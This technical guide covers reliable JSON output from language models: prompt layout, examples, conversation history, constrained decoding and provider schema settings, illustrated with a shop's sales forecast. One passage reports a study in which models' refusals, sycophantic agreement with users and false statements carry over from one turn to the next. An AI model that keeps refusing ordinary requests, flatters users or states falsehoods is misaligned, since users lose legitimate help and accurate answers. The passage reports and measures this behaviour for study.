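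Without reasoning, every pretrained language model that Nguyen and colleagues tested used a very specific description far less than an ideal predictor would, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that examples can also make up for a bad instruction. In two Qwen models, confidence recovered as examples were added if the instruction was wrong in a consistent way, but stayed low if the wrong instructions varied.

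These tests examine which task the model performs, not how it formats the answer. The argument also applies only to examples, not to past data. Last week's sales records aren't evidence that a shop wants its forecast as a list, though a model may treat them that way if it mistakes them for earlier answers.

### The model's own replies

Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that planted replies are artificial. In a real conversation, the model has usually written the earlier replies itself, and other studies have tested the effects of those replies.

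*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models on 48 arithmetic problems that the user revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Every reply had to end with a fixed line that either gave the final number or reported that the model needed more information. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when the prompt contained only the user's messages, but 69% when it also contained the model's earlier replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%, and a third model had a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

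When its own earlier replies were in the prompt, Mistral-7B tended to keep reporting that it needed more information, even on the last turn, when it had everything it needed. A parser would accept this wrong reply because its format is valid. JSON output with a status field could fail in the same way if the model repeats the old value along with the field name. Şenol cautions that the prompts also differed in length, so the content of the earlier replies may not be the only cause.

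Newer models have a milder version of the problem. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models a series of clues about a video and measured how often they repeated their previous answer when a new clue contradicted it. Fourteen open models did so 29% to 65% of the time, compared with 15% to 29% for four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers did not improve its accuracy.

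In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured whether broader kinds of behaviour carry over from one turn to the next: refusing a request, giving in to the user's opinion and stating falsehoods. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it continues after a reply that had it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that did not. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets. On the first of these, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after an answer.

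However, Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to get similar treatment even without carry-over. Most of the effect disappeared when they shuffled the topics. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same question after different previous replies. In that check, the sums for refusal were only 1.17 and 1.05, which suggests that the similarity of the questions accounts for much of the original result. The sums for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which they did not test on refusals, ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

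None of the behaviours was a format. But carry-over appeared strongest in conversations that repeated similar questions, and applications often do this. A shop, for example, might request a forecast every day.

### Text that nobody offered as an example

Past data, such as sales records, usually arrives in a user message rather than an assistant turn. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train models with tags that mark whether a message comes from the user or the assistant. A model could therefore give sales records less weight than its own replies when it chooses a format.

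Still, text can weaken an instruction without looking like an earlier reply. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to interpret one word as another and then had it complete a sentence. For example, the model might be told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

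Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the incomplete one, without explaining why it was there. The effect depended on how it related to the instruction:

- "The letter eats crumbs" uses the word as instructed, and the probabilities barely changed.
- "The mouse eats crumbs" is ordinary English, and it made "mouse" the more likely completion again.
- If the instruction was instead to read "mouse" as "letter", then "The letter eats crumbs" implied the opposite substitution and reversed the instruction's effect.
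- With that same instruction, "The mouse eats crumbs" weakened the effect but did not reverse it.

Without an instruction, these sentences had almost no effect on the completion. The ordinary sentence about the mouse is the closest match to the shop's records. Nobody presented it as an example or asked the model to imitate it, but one such sentence was enough to undo an explicit instruction.

The parallel has limits. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model, without reasoning, and built all 870 pairs from the same 30 words. Their instruction was about how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model would write, so a model could understand "letter" as instructed and still write "mouse". "Reply only with JSON" doesn't have this problem because it is directly about what to write.

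## How to lay out past data and examples in the prompt

The shop's developer can't change the model's weights but controls nearly all the text that the model might copy, including the records, any examples, and the earlier replies that the application sends back with each request. It makes sense to choose the layout of the records first, because each example contains records too.

### Past data in the reply's schema or marked off as reference

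The records can have the same form as the reply, as in the shop's second prompt, but they then look like finished replies, so the model may return one or continue the series. This layout also suits only records with the same fields as the reply. If the shop's records also had a "weather" field, the model might add one to the forecast, and the shop's schema would accept it, because JSON Schema allows extra fields unless a schema forbids them.

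Alternatively, the developer can leave the records as plain text and mark them off as reference material:

```
You forecast sales for a small shop. Reply only with JSON
in this form: {"day": string, "units": integer}

<past_sales>
Monday: 42
Tuesday: 38
Wednesday: 45
Thursday: 44
</past_sales>

The past sales are for reference only. Forecast the sales
for Friday. Reply with exactly one JSON object.
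```

The tags mark where the records begin and end, and a reminder of the format now follows the data. Google Cloud recommends such tags for setting off examples but gives no measurements of their effect. Removing the hyphens leaves the model one less thing to copy, but a reply of "Friday: 47" would still fail to parse.

A brief literature search found no controlled test that gave a model the same records once as a plain list and once in the output schema. It also did not find the original report that a plain list of past data can lead a model to reply with a plain list.

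The closest experiment is about two structured notations. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, gave models a long catalogue of software functions and a user's request, such as a question about a bank balance. The model had to write the matching function call. The catalogue was in either JSON or YAML, a notation that usually puts a hyphen in front of each list item, and the reply had to be in one or the other. This table shows how many of the replies to 729 requests had valid syntax:

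| Model | JSON data, JSON reply | YAML data, JSON reply | JSON data, YAML reply | YAML data, YAML reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 88.0% | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-Small 22B | 98.6% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.2% | 98.4% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Command-R 35B | 96.9% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.3% |

The notation of the reply mattered far more than whether the data matched it. If matching helped much, the first column would be clearly higher than the second, and the fourth higher than the third. Only Llama gained noticeably from matching JSON, and it did worse when both were in YAML. Mistral-Small's two zeros suggest that it made one consistent mistake in YAML, which Song and colleagues don't explain.

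The second column is the most relevant to the shop because it combines data that probably had hyphens with a request for JSON. Three of the four models still produced valid JSON at least 96% of the time, so format copying that broke the syntax can't have been very common there. The third column is weaker evidence about copying because almost any JSON text is also valid YAML, so a model that copied the catalogue's notation would have passed the check anyway.

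When Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each reply with the correct call, all four models also scored higher with a JSON catalogue, whichever notation the reply had to use. The models may have found the right function more easily in JSON. All four date from 2024 and were run in a compressed form, so newer or uncompressed models could differ.

How steps are grouped can matter as well as their notation. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on editing presentations in Google Slides, sometimes with a recording of the clicks and keystrokes needed for the task. The recording was either a flat numbered list or the same steps grouped under headings such as "Select title element". On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the model succeeded in 33 without a recording, 37 with the flat list and 39 with the grouped one. On 42 precisely worded tasks, it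 succeeded in 36 or 37 whatever the layout.

The difference between flat and grouped recordings therefore rests on two vague tasks, with three runs each. In one, the model had to make a title and subtitle consistent. It succeeded in all three runs without a recording, none with the flat list and two with the grouped list. Xing and colleagues think the model confused the steps for the title with those for the subtitle, which the flat list mixed together. The other task, making a slide look professional, followed a similar pattern, as did two of the precise tasks. This is weak evidence for a general rule, and it concerns task success rather than parsing, because the model made its edits through an interface that already imposed a structure.

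Still, grouping takes little effort. If the shop sold bread and milk, separate sections for the two products would be safer than one list that alternates between them. For the simple forecast, the records fit the reply's schema exactly, so it is reasonable to start with that schema inside the tags. The developer can then compare it with the tagged plain text on the model they are using.

### Adding examples to the instruction

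An example for the shop consists of some earlier records, the request and the desired reply:

```
You forecast sales for a small shop. Reply only with JSON
in this form: {"day": string, "units": integer}

<example>
<past_sales>
{"day": "Tuesday", "units": 33}
{"day": "Wednesday", "units": 36}
{"day": "Thursday", "units": 35}
{"day": "Friday", "units": 39}
</past_sales>
Forecast the sales for Saturday. Reply with exactly one
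JSON object.
{"day": "Saturday", "units": 52}
</example>

<past_sales>
{"day": "Monday", "units": 42}
{"day": "Tuesday", "units": 38}
{"day": "Wednesday", "units": 45}
{"day": "Thursday", "units": 44}
</past_sales>
Forecast the sales for Friday. Reply with exactly one
JSON object.
```

The 52 is the number the shop actually sold that Saturday, not a model's earlier prediction. The example's reply has no label such as "Output:" before it, because if the model copied the label, its reply would fail to parse.

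Developers can also send an example as a pair of messages, with the records in a user message and only the object in an assistant message. The assistant message then has to look exactly like the desired reply, as one contributor points out in *AI triage examples not sent properly?*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse. If the reply should be a tool call (a structured request to run a function), the example has to be a tool call too.

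In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, a Llama-3 model broke down the reasoning in logic problems. It sometimes added quotation marks, left out commas or failed to close braces, which are errors in JSON syntax rather than replies in another format. Unreadable replies fell from 16% to 2% after the team changed both the examples and the instruction. Anyone who adopts the team's fenced examples also needs code that removes the fence before parsing.

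In *When Demonstrations Fail*, a larger study that separates the effect of examples from that of instructions, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept sound as well as text. The models had to transcribe speech, identify a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer questions about a recording. Each reply had to follow a format, such as JSON, all capitals, a fixed opening or ending, or visible step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the replies had the required format. The last column averages over prompts with one to eight examples.

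| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and one example | One example, no instruction | One to eight examples, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40% | 56% | 23% | 40% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95% | 98% | 34% | 71% |
| BLSP-Emo | 67% | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 83% | 91% | 59% | 82% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60% | 99% | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 99% | 100% | 69% | 79% |
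| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 92% | 99% | 73% | 81% |

When the prompt included the instruction, adding one example helped every model, and it helped most where the instruction alone worked poorly. More examples added little. BLSP-Emo, for instance, averaged 97% across prompts with one to eight examples, slightly below its score with one.

More examples may still improve the contents of the reply, but the best number is hard to predict. *LLMSR@XLLM25* tested one to four examples for each of two steps. In the first step, which extracts the conditions of a problem, the score out of 1 was 0.67 with one example, 0.75 with two, 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four. In the second step, which picks out the statements in a chain of reasoning, the scores were 0.31, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.30. The paper suggests that longer prompts dilute the useful patterns, but this doesn't explain why two examples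 did worse than both one and three in the second step. The choice of examples probably mattered as much as the number, since there were only 24 annotated problems to choose from.

Google Cloud also advises developers to experiment with the number of examples, because too few may have no effect and too many can make the model fit them too closely. For a short, familiar format like the shop's, the audio results suggest starting with one example and adding more only if a test shows a benefit.

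### Keeping the instruction

Deleting the sentence that describes the format saves a few tokens but risks lower compliance, even when the prompt includes examples. When Piao and colleagues removed the format instruction from both the request and the examples, every model complied less often, as the last two columns of the audio results show. Averaged over one to eight examples, compliance fell by 7 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With one example, the loss on the table's tasks ranged from 13 points for Phi-4 to 65 for DeSTA.

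DeSTA and Gemini followed the instruction best but were not the best at inferring the format from examples. BLSP-Emo and Phi-4 did better with examples alone than with the instruction alone. If a prompt relies on only an instruction or only examples, the output could therefore follow the format much less often when a developer moves the application to another model.

These percentages measure compliance rather than how often the output parses. For example, a correct answer without visible reasoning would count as non-compliant if the format required reasoning. Piao and colleagues note that models trained to handle sound tend to follow instructions less well than text-only models, so the loss may not be the same size in a text-only forecast.

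Longer instructions don't always help. In a further test, Piao and colleagues also removed the task description and left only recordings with correctly formatted answers. Compliance rose for most models, with Phi-4's average going from 90% to 97%. GPT-5 had reworded the task descriptions to vary them, and Piao and colleagues suspect that this variation distracted the models from the format. But without a description, the models often failed to identify the task, so the shop can't leave out the request for a forecast. It can at least word the request the same way in the example and at the end of the prompt, as above.

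Google Cloud's guide recommends that developers always combine examples with clear instructions, since models might otherwise pick up unintended patterns. These instructions may have to address a particular model's habits. In the arithmetic test by Galeone and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 9B put a code fence around every reply, as GPT-4o did. Working from these failures, an automated tool wrote a new prompt that forbade markdown and code blocks, and about 80% of the replies on a validation set were then correct and readable. Verma tested a prompt that also shows a fenced reply as an example of what not to do.

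For a model with this habit, the shop's last line could read:

```
Forecast the sales for Friday. Reply with exactly one
JSON object and no code fence.
```

The instruction has less work to do under constrained decoding, which blocks a fence or a list outright.

### Contents that leak from an example

A model can copy an example's content as well as its layout. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) noticed this in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* while testing how well models map the steps of a problem. For instance, finding out where a film's director was born requires first finding out who directed the film. The models received the steps for 2,417 such questions and had to return the links between them as JSON. Every step had to lead, directly or through others, to the final question.

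The prompt contained a short sample of the JSON and an explicit warning not to copy the sample's pattern of links. Liu and colleagues tried five versions of the sample and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows how many of the replies from two small models left at least part of the map unconnected:

| Sample in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One link between real step names, q1 to q2 | 47.2% | 47.4% |
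| One link between real step names, q1 to q3 | 26.0% | 9.4% |
| Placeholder names in a chain that reaches the final question | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Placeholder names in two branches that join and reach the final question | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| One link between placeholders in angle brackets | 28.1% | 29.2% |

The first sample had no link to the final question, and nearly half the replies left it out too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to mimicry. A chain that included the link and used placeholder names that could not occur in the real problem almost eliminated the omissions. The names alone seem not to have been enough, because more than a quarter of the maps were still incomplete when the sample had placeholders but no link to the final question (last row). Some models might also omit the link without any sample, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

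Counting parse failures would not have revealed any of this, because at least 98% of the replies parsed in every condition, helped by a JSON setting on the servers that supported it and by retries for incomplete replies. The angle brackets also made Llama-3.1-8B break the schema more often. Only 73% of its replies satisfied the schema with that sample, compared with over 99% with the others. A skeleton with no realistic values is therefore not necessarily the safest choice.

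Larger models were less sensitive. Qwen3-32B left at most 0.3% of its maps unconnected, whichever sample was in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B also rarely left out the link, but its share of completely correct maps rose from 78% with the first sample to 87% with the placeholder chain. So the contents of an example can affect even a fairly large model that rarely leaves out the link.

Xing and colleagues saw something similar in two of their precise tasks, where the recordings contained positions or colours that didn't fit the task. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in every run without a recording but failed in every run with one, whatever the recording's layout.

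This is a reason for the shop to make the example complete and its values easy to recognise. The example above asks about a Saturday and has a reply of 52, so a forecast for "Saturday" would clearly contain a copied value. If the example were about a Friday, the program could not tell a copied day from a correct one. If the developer adds an optional "reason" field to the schema, the example should include it, or the replies may leave it out. With several examples, it helps to vary the days and quantities so that the examples share only their field names.

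### Storing earlier turns

When an application keeps a conversation history, it is safer to save the JSON the model returned than the text shown to the user. Suppose the shop's program parses the forecast and shows the owner the sentence "We expect to sell 47 units on Friday." If the program saves that sentence as the assistant's message, the next prompt will contain a prose reply that looks like the model's own. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, a single planted reply in that position made some models stop following an instruction.

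Developers describe a similar problem with tool calls. In *Workaround for issues with chat memory and LLM tool calling?*, a thread on the forum of the web framework Vaadin, a user complains that Spring AI, a Java library, leaves tool calls out of its stored conversations. The user says the model calls the tool for the first command but not for the next, because the history makes it look as if the first succeeded without a tool call. The user reports no test of this explanation. DataRobot offers a software module that rebuilds earlier turns with their real tool calls and results instead of flattening them into text, but its documentation doesn't include measurements of how much this helps.

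DSPy is a Python framework for building programs around language models. In its documentation, *Managing Conversation History* shows two ways to store a conversation. The normal method turns each earlier exchange into a user message and an assistant message. The assistant message has the same field headings as the reply the program expects next, so every earlier turn in effect becomes another example of the format. The newest user message also repeats the format instruction. When an example itself includes an earlier conversation, DSPy instead puts that conversation into a single user message, as JSON data under a heading marked "history". The stated reason is compatibility with OpenAI's message format, not any difference in the replies.

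Real messages make sense when the earlier replies are in the right format and the conversation matters. A labelled data section is better for replies that were in another format, or that the model needs only as information. A model may copy from either, and no study mentioned so far compares them directly.

A long history in one format can also lead a model to repeat earlier actions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this problem in Manus, an AI agent whose prompt grows with every action and its result. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the prompt was full of them. Ji's team therefore added small variations to the stored actions and results, such as different templates, phrasing and order.

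Ji gives no measurements, and the repeated actions were errors of judgement rather than parsing failures. Although the advice seems to conflict with Google Cloud's advice to format examples consistently, the two are compatible for a program that parses replies if the reply format stays the same. The shop could vary how it words its requests, but the saved forecasts should always have the same field names. A long run of nearly identical forecasts could still lead the model to produce another similar number, which would parse without error.

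It is best to settle the stored format before the conversation starts. Ji recommends only adding to the end of a prompt, because model providers charge less for text at the start that they have already processed. With Claude Sonnet in 2025, such text cost a tenth of the normal price. Any change to an old message, even a different order of the fields in a JSON object, loses the discount for all the text from that point on.

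When an application uses several schemas, the model may also reply in the wrong one. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had models play a game in which each round had two stages. The players first broadcast a word and then chose an action, with a different JSON schema for each stage. Some models occasionally used one stage's schema in the other, although the instructions specified the right one each time. El Mir and colleagues don't report how often this happened and didn't investigate the cause. The two stages were closely related, so the models may have confused them without copying an earlier reply. Using a separate conversation for each schema would at least remove earlier replies in the other schema as a possible source of the error.

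The shop doesn't need a conversation at all. Each day's forecast depends on the sales figures, not on what the model said the day before, so the program can start with a fresh prompt every time. Şenol's arithmetic experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini did better without its own earlier replies in the prompt, points the same way. If the owner wants the model to take its past errors into account, the earlier forecasts can go into the user message as data, in a section of their own:

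```
<past_sales>
{"day": "Monday", "units": 42}
{"day": "Tuesday", "units": 38}
{"day": "Wednesday", "units": 45}
{"day": "Thursday", "units": 44}
</past_sales>

<earlier_forecasts>
{"day": "Wednesday", "units": 41}
{"day": "Thursday", "units": 46}
</earlier_forecasts>

Forecast the sales for Friday. Reply with exactly one
JSON object and no code fence.
```

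## Forcing the reply to fit a schema during generation

Changing the prompt can make a plain list less likely, but the software that picks the tokens can still pick a hyphen. Constrained decoding changes that software so that it removes the hyphen from the choices, whatever probability the model gave it.

### The algorithm

Before generation starts, a program called a grammar engine compiles the schema into rules that determine what may come next in any unfinished reply. For a flat schema like the shop's, the rules can be a finite automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them. Schemas that nest objects to any depth need a grammar, which also tracks which brackets are still open.

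Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that then produces the reply:

1. The engine updates its state with the text generated so far.
2. It gives every token in the vocabulary a 1 if the token may come next and a 0 if it may not. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
4. The software applies the mask, so that blocked tokens have a probability of zero, and rescales the others to add up to 1.
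5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, and the loop continues as in ordinary generation.

If P(t) is the model's probability for token t and m(t) is the token's mask value, the new probability is

P′(t) = m(t) · P(t) / Σ m(u) · P(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model has read the list of past sales and is about to start the sales forecast. It gives the hyphen a probability of 0.6, the opening brace 0.3, and all other tokens a total of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The schema requires an object, so the reply must start with the brace.

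| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-` | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{` | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply now has to start with a brace. The same mask blocks a code fence or an opening like "Here is the forecast". At later steps, the engine leaves the model more or less freedom depending on its position in the schema. This table leaves out optional spaces and assumes that the engine keeps the fields in the schema's order:

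| Reply so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| `{` | The field name `"day"` |
| `{"day":` | An opening quotation mark |
| `{"day": "Fri` | More text, or the closing quotation mark |
| `{"day": "Friday", "units":` | A digit or a minus sign |
| `{"day": "Friday", "units": 47` | Another digit, or the closing brace |
| `{"day": "Friday", "units": 47}` | Only the end of the reply |

The last row also rules out a second object for Saturday.

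When only one continuation is possible, as with a field name, some engines insert it without running the model. This can make constrained generation faster than ordinary generation. Geng and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B on a set of schemas for function calls. The median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, an engine that inserts text this way. With two other engines, Llamacpp and Outlines, it was about 30. Outlines needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a schema, while Guidance and Llamacpp needed almost no time.

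### The preference for a list remains

The mask doesn't change the weights or the prompt, so the list is still the more probable reply without the mask. If the model had given the brace a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the rescaled probability would still be 1 and the first token would be the same. A developer who looks only at the replies can't tell these cases apart. If the application later moves to a server without constrained decoding, the lists can come back.

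The preference can also affect the reply wherever the schema leaves a choice. The shop's schema allows any text in the "day" field, so the engine would accept this:

```
{"day": "- Friday: 47", "units": 47}
```

It would accept `"units": -47` too. A stricter schema closes both gaps:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "day": {"type": "string", "enum": ["Monday", "Tuesday",
      "Wednesday", "Thursday", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]},
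    "units": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["day", "units"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" lists the permitted values, and the last line forbids extra fields, such as a copied "weather" field.

Blocking a token can also make a reply less accurate, even if the reply still parses. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema requires a number. The engine blocks the comma, and the model might then write 890000 instead of 89000.

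### JSON mode, schema enforcement and strict tool calls

Model providers offer several settings with similar names, and they don't all enforce a schema.

JSON mode only makes the reply valid JSON. It would stop the parse failure `- Friday: 47` but not the schema violation `{"Friday": 47}`. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gave this gap as the reason for a new setting that makes the reply follow the developer's schema. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends the newer setting wherever a model supports it. If no message asks for JSON, a model in JSON mode may generate blank space until it reaches the length limit, presumably because JSON allows any amount of it between tokens. OpenAI's servers therefore reject a JSON mode request that doesn't contain the word "JSON".

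Google's equivalent is weaker. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, asking for JSON without a schema is only "a strong hint", which leaves a small risk of malformed output.

Schema enforcement applies the developer's schema to the model's final answer. This is the right setting for the shop because its program needs one forecast object.

Strict tool calls apply a schema to the inputs of each call. In Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a developer turns this on for each tool by adding `strict: true` to its definition. If the shop let the model place orders with a supplier, the product and quantity in each order would need this setting. A schema for the final answer would not cover them, because Anthropic's *Structured outputs* applies that schema only to the answer. It doesn't apply to the model's reasoning either, so a reasoning model can still think in ordinary prose before it writes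 the JSON. A program that uses both settings in one request has to handle both tool calls and final answers, since the model may call a tool before it answers.

### What the providers guarantee

Anthropic guarantees schema-compliant replies through constrained decoding, and OpenAI also promises that its models will always follow the supplied schema. Both then list exceptions.

One is a refusal for safety reasons, which need not fit the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the reply with the stop reason "refusal", but the request still counts as successful and the developer still pays for the tokens. At Anthropic, a schema can itself cause a refusal if one of its fields asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the shop's optional "reason" field should ask for a short explanation.

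Replies can also be truncated. The engine only makes sure that each token is a legal continuation, so a reply that reaches the length limit can stop at `{"day": "Friday", "un`, which the parser will reject. Both companies report truncation in the response, and a program should check for it before parsing.

Anthropic also doesn't guarantee capitalisation. If a schema permits the value "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. This typically affects the first letter of a word after a space, so a single-word value such as "Friday" is probably safe. Anthropic advises ignoring capitalisation when comparing such values.

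The remaining exclusions concern the schema. Each company supports only part of JSON Schema, and the parts differ:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's *Structured outputs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length limits for strings | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| Length limits for arrays | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | No, but a value can be null | Yes |
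| Extra fields | Always forbidden | Always forbidden | The developer decides |
| Unsupported keyword | Error | Error | Ignored |

OpenAI doesn't make clear whether a schema can limit string length. It omits these limits from its list of supported keywords, but includes them among the features that fine-tuned models "additionally" lack, which suggests that other models may support them.

The stricter forecast schema would work at OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic would reject it because of the "minimum" keyword. Removing the keyword allows negative forecasts again, so the program has to check for them. Anthropic's Python library does some of this work by converting the developer's schema into one that the server accepts, then validating the reply.

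With an error, the developer at least learns that a rule is missing. Google's approach is riskier in this respect, because a schema that limits a text field to 200 characters gets a normal reply even if the text has 300. Verma's test of prompt-only enforcement used length caps like this one, so turning on enforcement might not have prevented those violations. The program's own validator should still check the full schema.

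Enforcing a schema also has drawbacks. Anthropic compiles each new schema on first use, which delays the first reply, and keeps the result for 24 hours after its last use. It limits compilation to 180 seconds and rejects schemas that are too complex. It also adds a description of the format to the system message, and those extra tokens cost money. Changing the schema in the middle of a conversation loses the discount for text that Anthropic has already processed.

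### How much of a schema the engines can enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, mostly from public code repositories, and used them to test four open engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. The open engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and a prompt with two examples. An engine failed if it rejected the schema, took more than 40 seconds to compile it or to generate a reply, or produced a reply that a separate validator rejected. This table shows the percentage of schemas for which each engine or service produced a valid reply, with the GitHub schemas grouped by size.

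| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

For simple schemas like the shop's, all the engines did well, but so did the small model on its own. On the harder GitHub schemas, Outlines did worse than the model alone, mainly because it timed out. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to handle some features, such as limits on the length of an array.

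OpenAI and Google scored low because they rejected most of the schemas. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the reply was valid at least 92% of the time in every group, and always in five of the eight groups that Geng and colleagues tested. These two rows are from early 2025 and are out of date. Google later added support for several keywords, including those for numeric limits and for references from one part of a schema to another, according to its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. The rows also can't be compared directly with the others, because the underlying models are different.

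Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with data that a validator should accept or reject. An engine can be too strict and block valid data, or too loose and allow invalid data. The tests fall into 45 categories, each covering one feature or a group of related features. Guidance was too loose in one category, but it failed to compile at least one schema in 25. XGrammar had compilation errors in 3 categories and was too loose in 38.

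A loose engine, which accepts a schema without enforcing all its rules, is harder to notice in production because the model usually follows the unenforced rules anyway and violations are only occasional. Geng and colleagues consider looseness a legitimate strategy if the engine's developers are open about it.

Guidance did best in most of these comparisons. Its own project hosts the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, though the schemas and test suite are public. The engines have probably changed since, so developers should test the one they use on their own schema.

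### Enforcement with and without an example in the prompt

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested whether an example like the one in the shop's prompt is still useful when the server already enforces the schema. In the test, 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters had to extract data from 995 short emails, such as sick-leave notices and requests to borrow equipment, and return it as JSON.

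The researchers ran every model with five combinations of prompt and server settings. The prompt either contained the schema and an example or didn't mention the structure. The server either enforced nothing, ran in JSON mode or enforced the schema. In the table, "correct" and "failed" count replies, while the middle columns count individual faults, so one reply can add several faults.

| Prompt | Server | Correct | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed |
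|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | JSON mode | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example | JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| No structure | Schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema and example | Schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Each row covers 21,890 replies, one from each of 22 models for each of 995 emails. With the schema and example alone, 7.3% of replies were unusable, even though the researchers' code tried to extract JSON from any surrounding text. Most of those failures came from the small Phi-3 models. Also enforcing the schema during generation reduced the failures to less than 0.1%.

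The last two rows are the relevant ones for the shop. With the schema already enforced, adding it to the prompt with an example raised the number of correct replies by about a quarter and cut wrong values and extra fields by more than a quarter. The mask can force a reply to include a "units" field, but it doesn't give the model a description of what belongs there. The experiment added the schema and the example together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

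Enforcement also came with more wrong values than the prompt alone. Some of the increase may come from replies that would have failed completely without enforcement and now contain values that can be counted as wrong. But this can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one failed reply without enforcement, and its fully correct replies still fell from 433 to 364.

Tenckhoff and colleagues ranked the combinations for each model with a score that gives 10 points for a correct reply and deducts 1 for a wrong value or extra field, 2 for something missing and 15 for a failure. The prompt alone scored highest for 11 models, the prompt with an enforced schema for 8 and the prompt with JSON mode for 3. But applying the same points to the totals in the table gives about 53,200 for the prompt with enforcement and 34,000 for the prompt alone. Enforcement slightly lowers the scores of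 reliable models but prevents many failures in unreliable ones. A developer whose program can't tolerate a parse failure should probably use both the prompt and enforcement, especially with a small model.

### When examples conflict with the enforced schema

Google has given the opposite advice. Mintlify's *json response*, a copy of the guide to Google's Python library, warns against repeating the schema in the prompt or including examples of the expected JSON, because either can lower the quality of the output. A copy of older Google documentation on Apidog warns that the output can ramble if the fields in the examples are in a different order from those in the schema.

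Field order matters because the mask can enforce a different order from the one in the example. Suppose the shop adds a "reason" field after "units", in both the schema and the example, but the engine produces fields alphabetically. After "day", the example makes "units" by far the most likely name, but the engine allows only "reason". The model then has to explain a number before writing it, in a reply that no longer looks like the example. Every later token continues a text that the model would have given a very low probability.

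This used to happen easily with Gemini because the service sorted fields alphabetically by default, so a developer could write the schema and the examples in the same order and still get a conflict. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, called the sorting a big design flaw after testing Gemini 1.5 Flash. In November 2025, Google announced that its Gemini API would keep the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which removes the most likely cause of the conflict.

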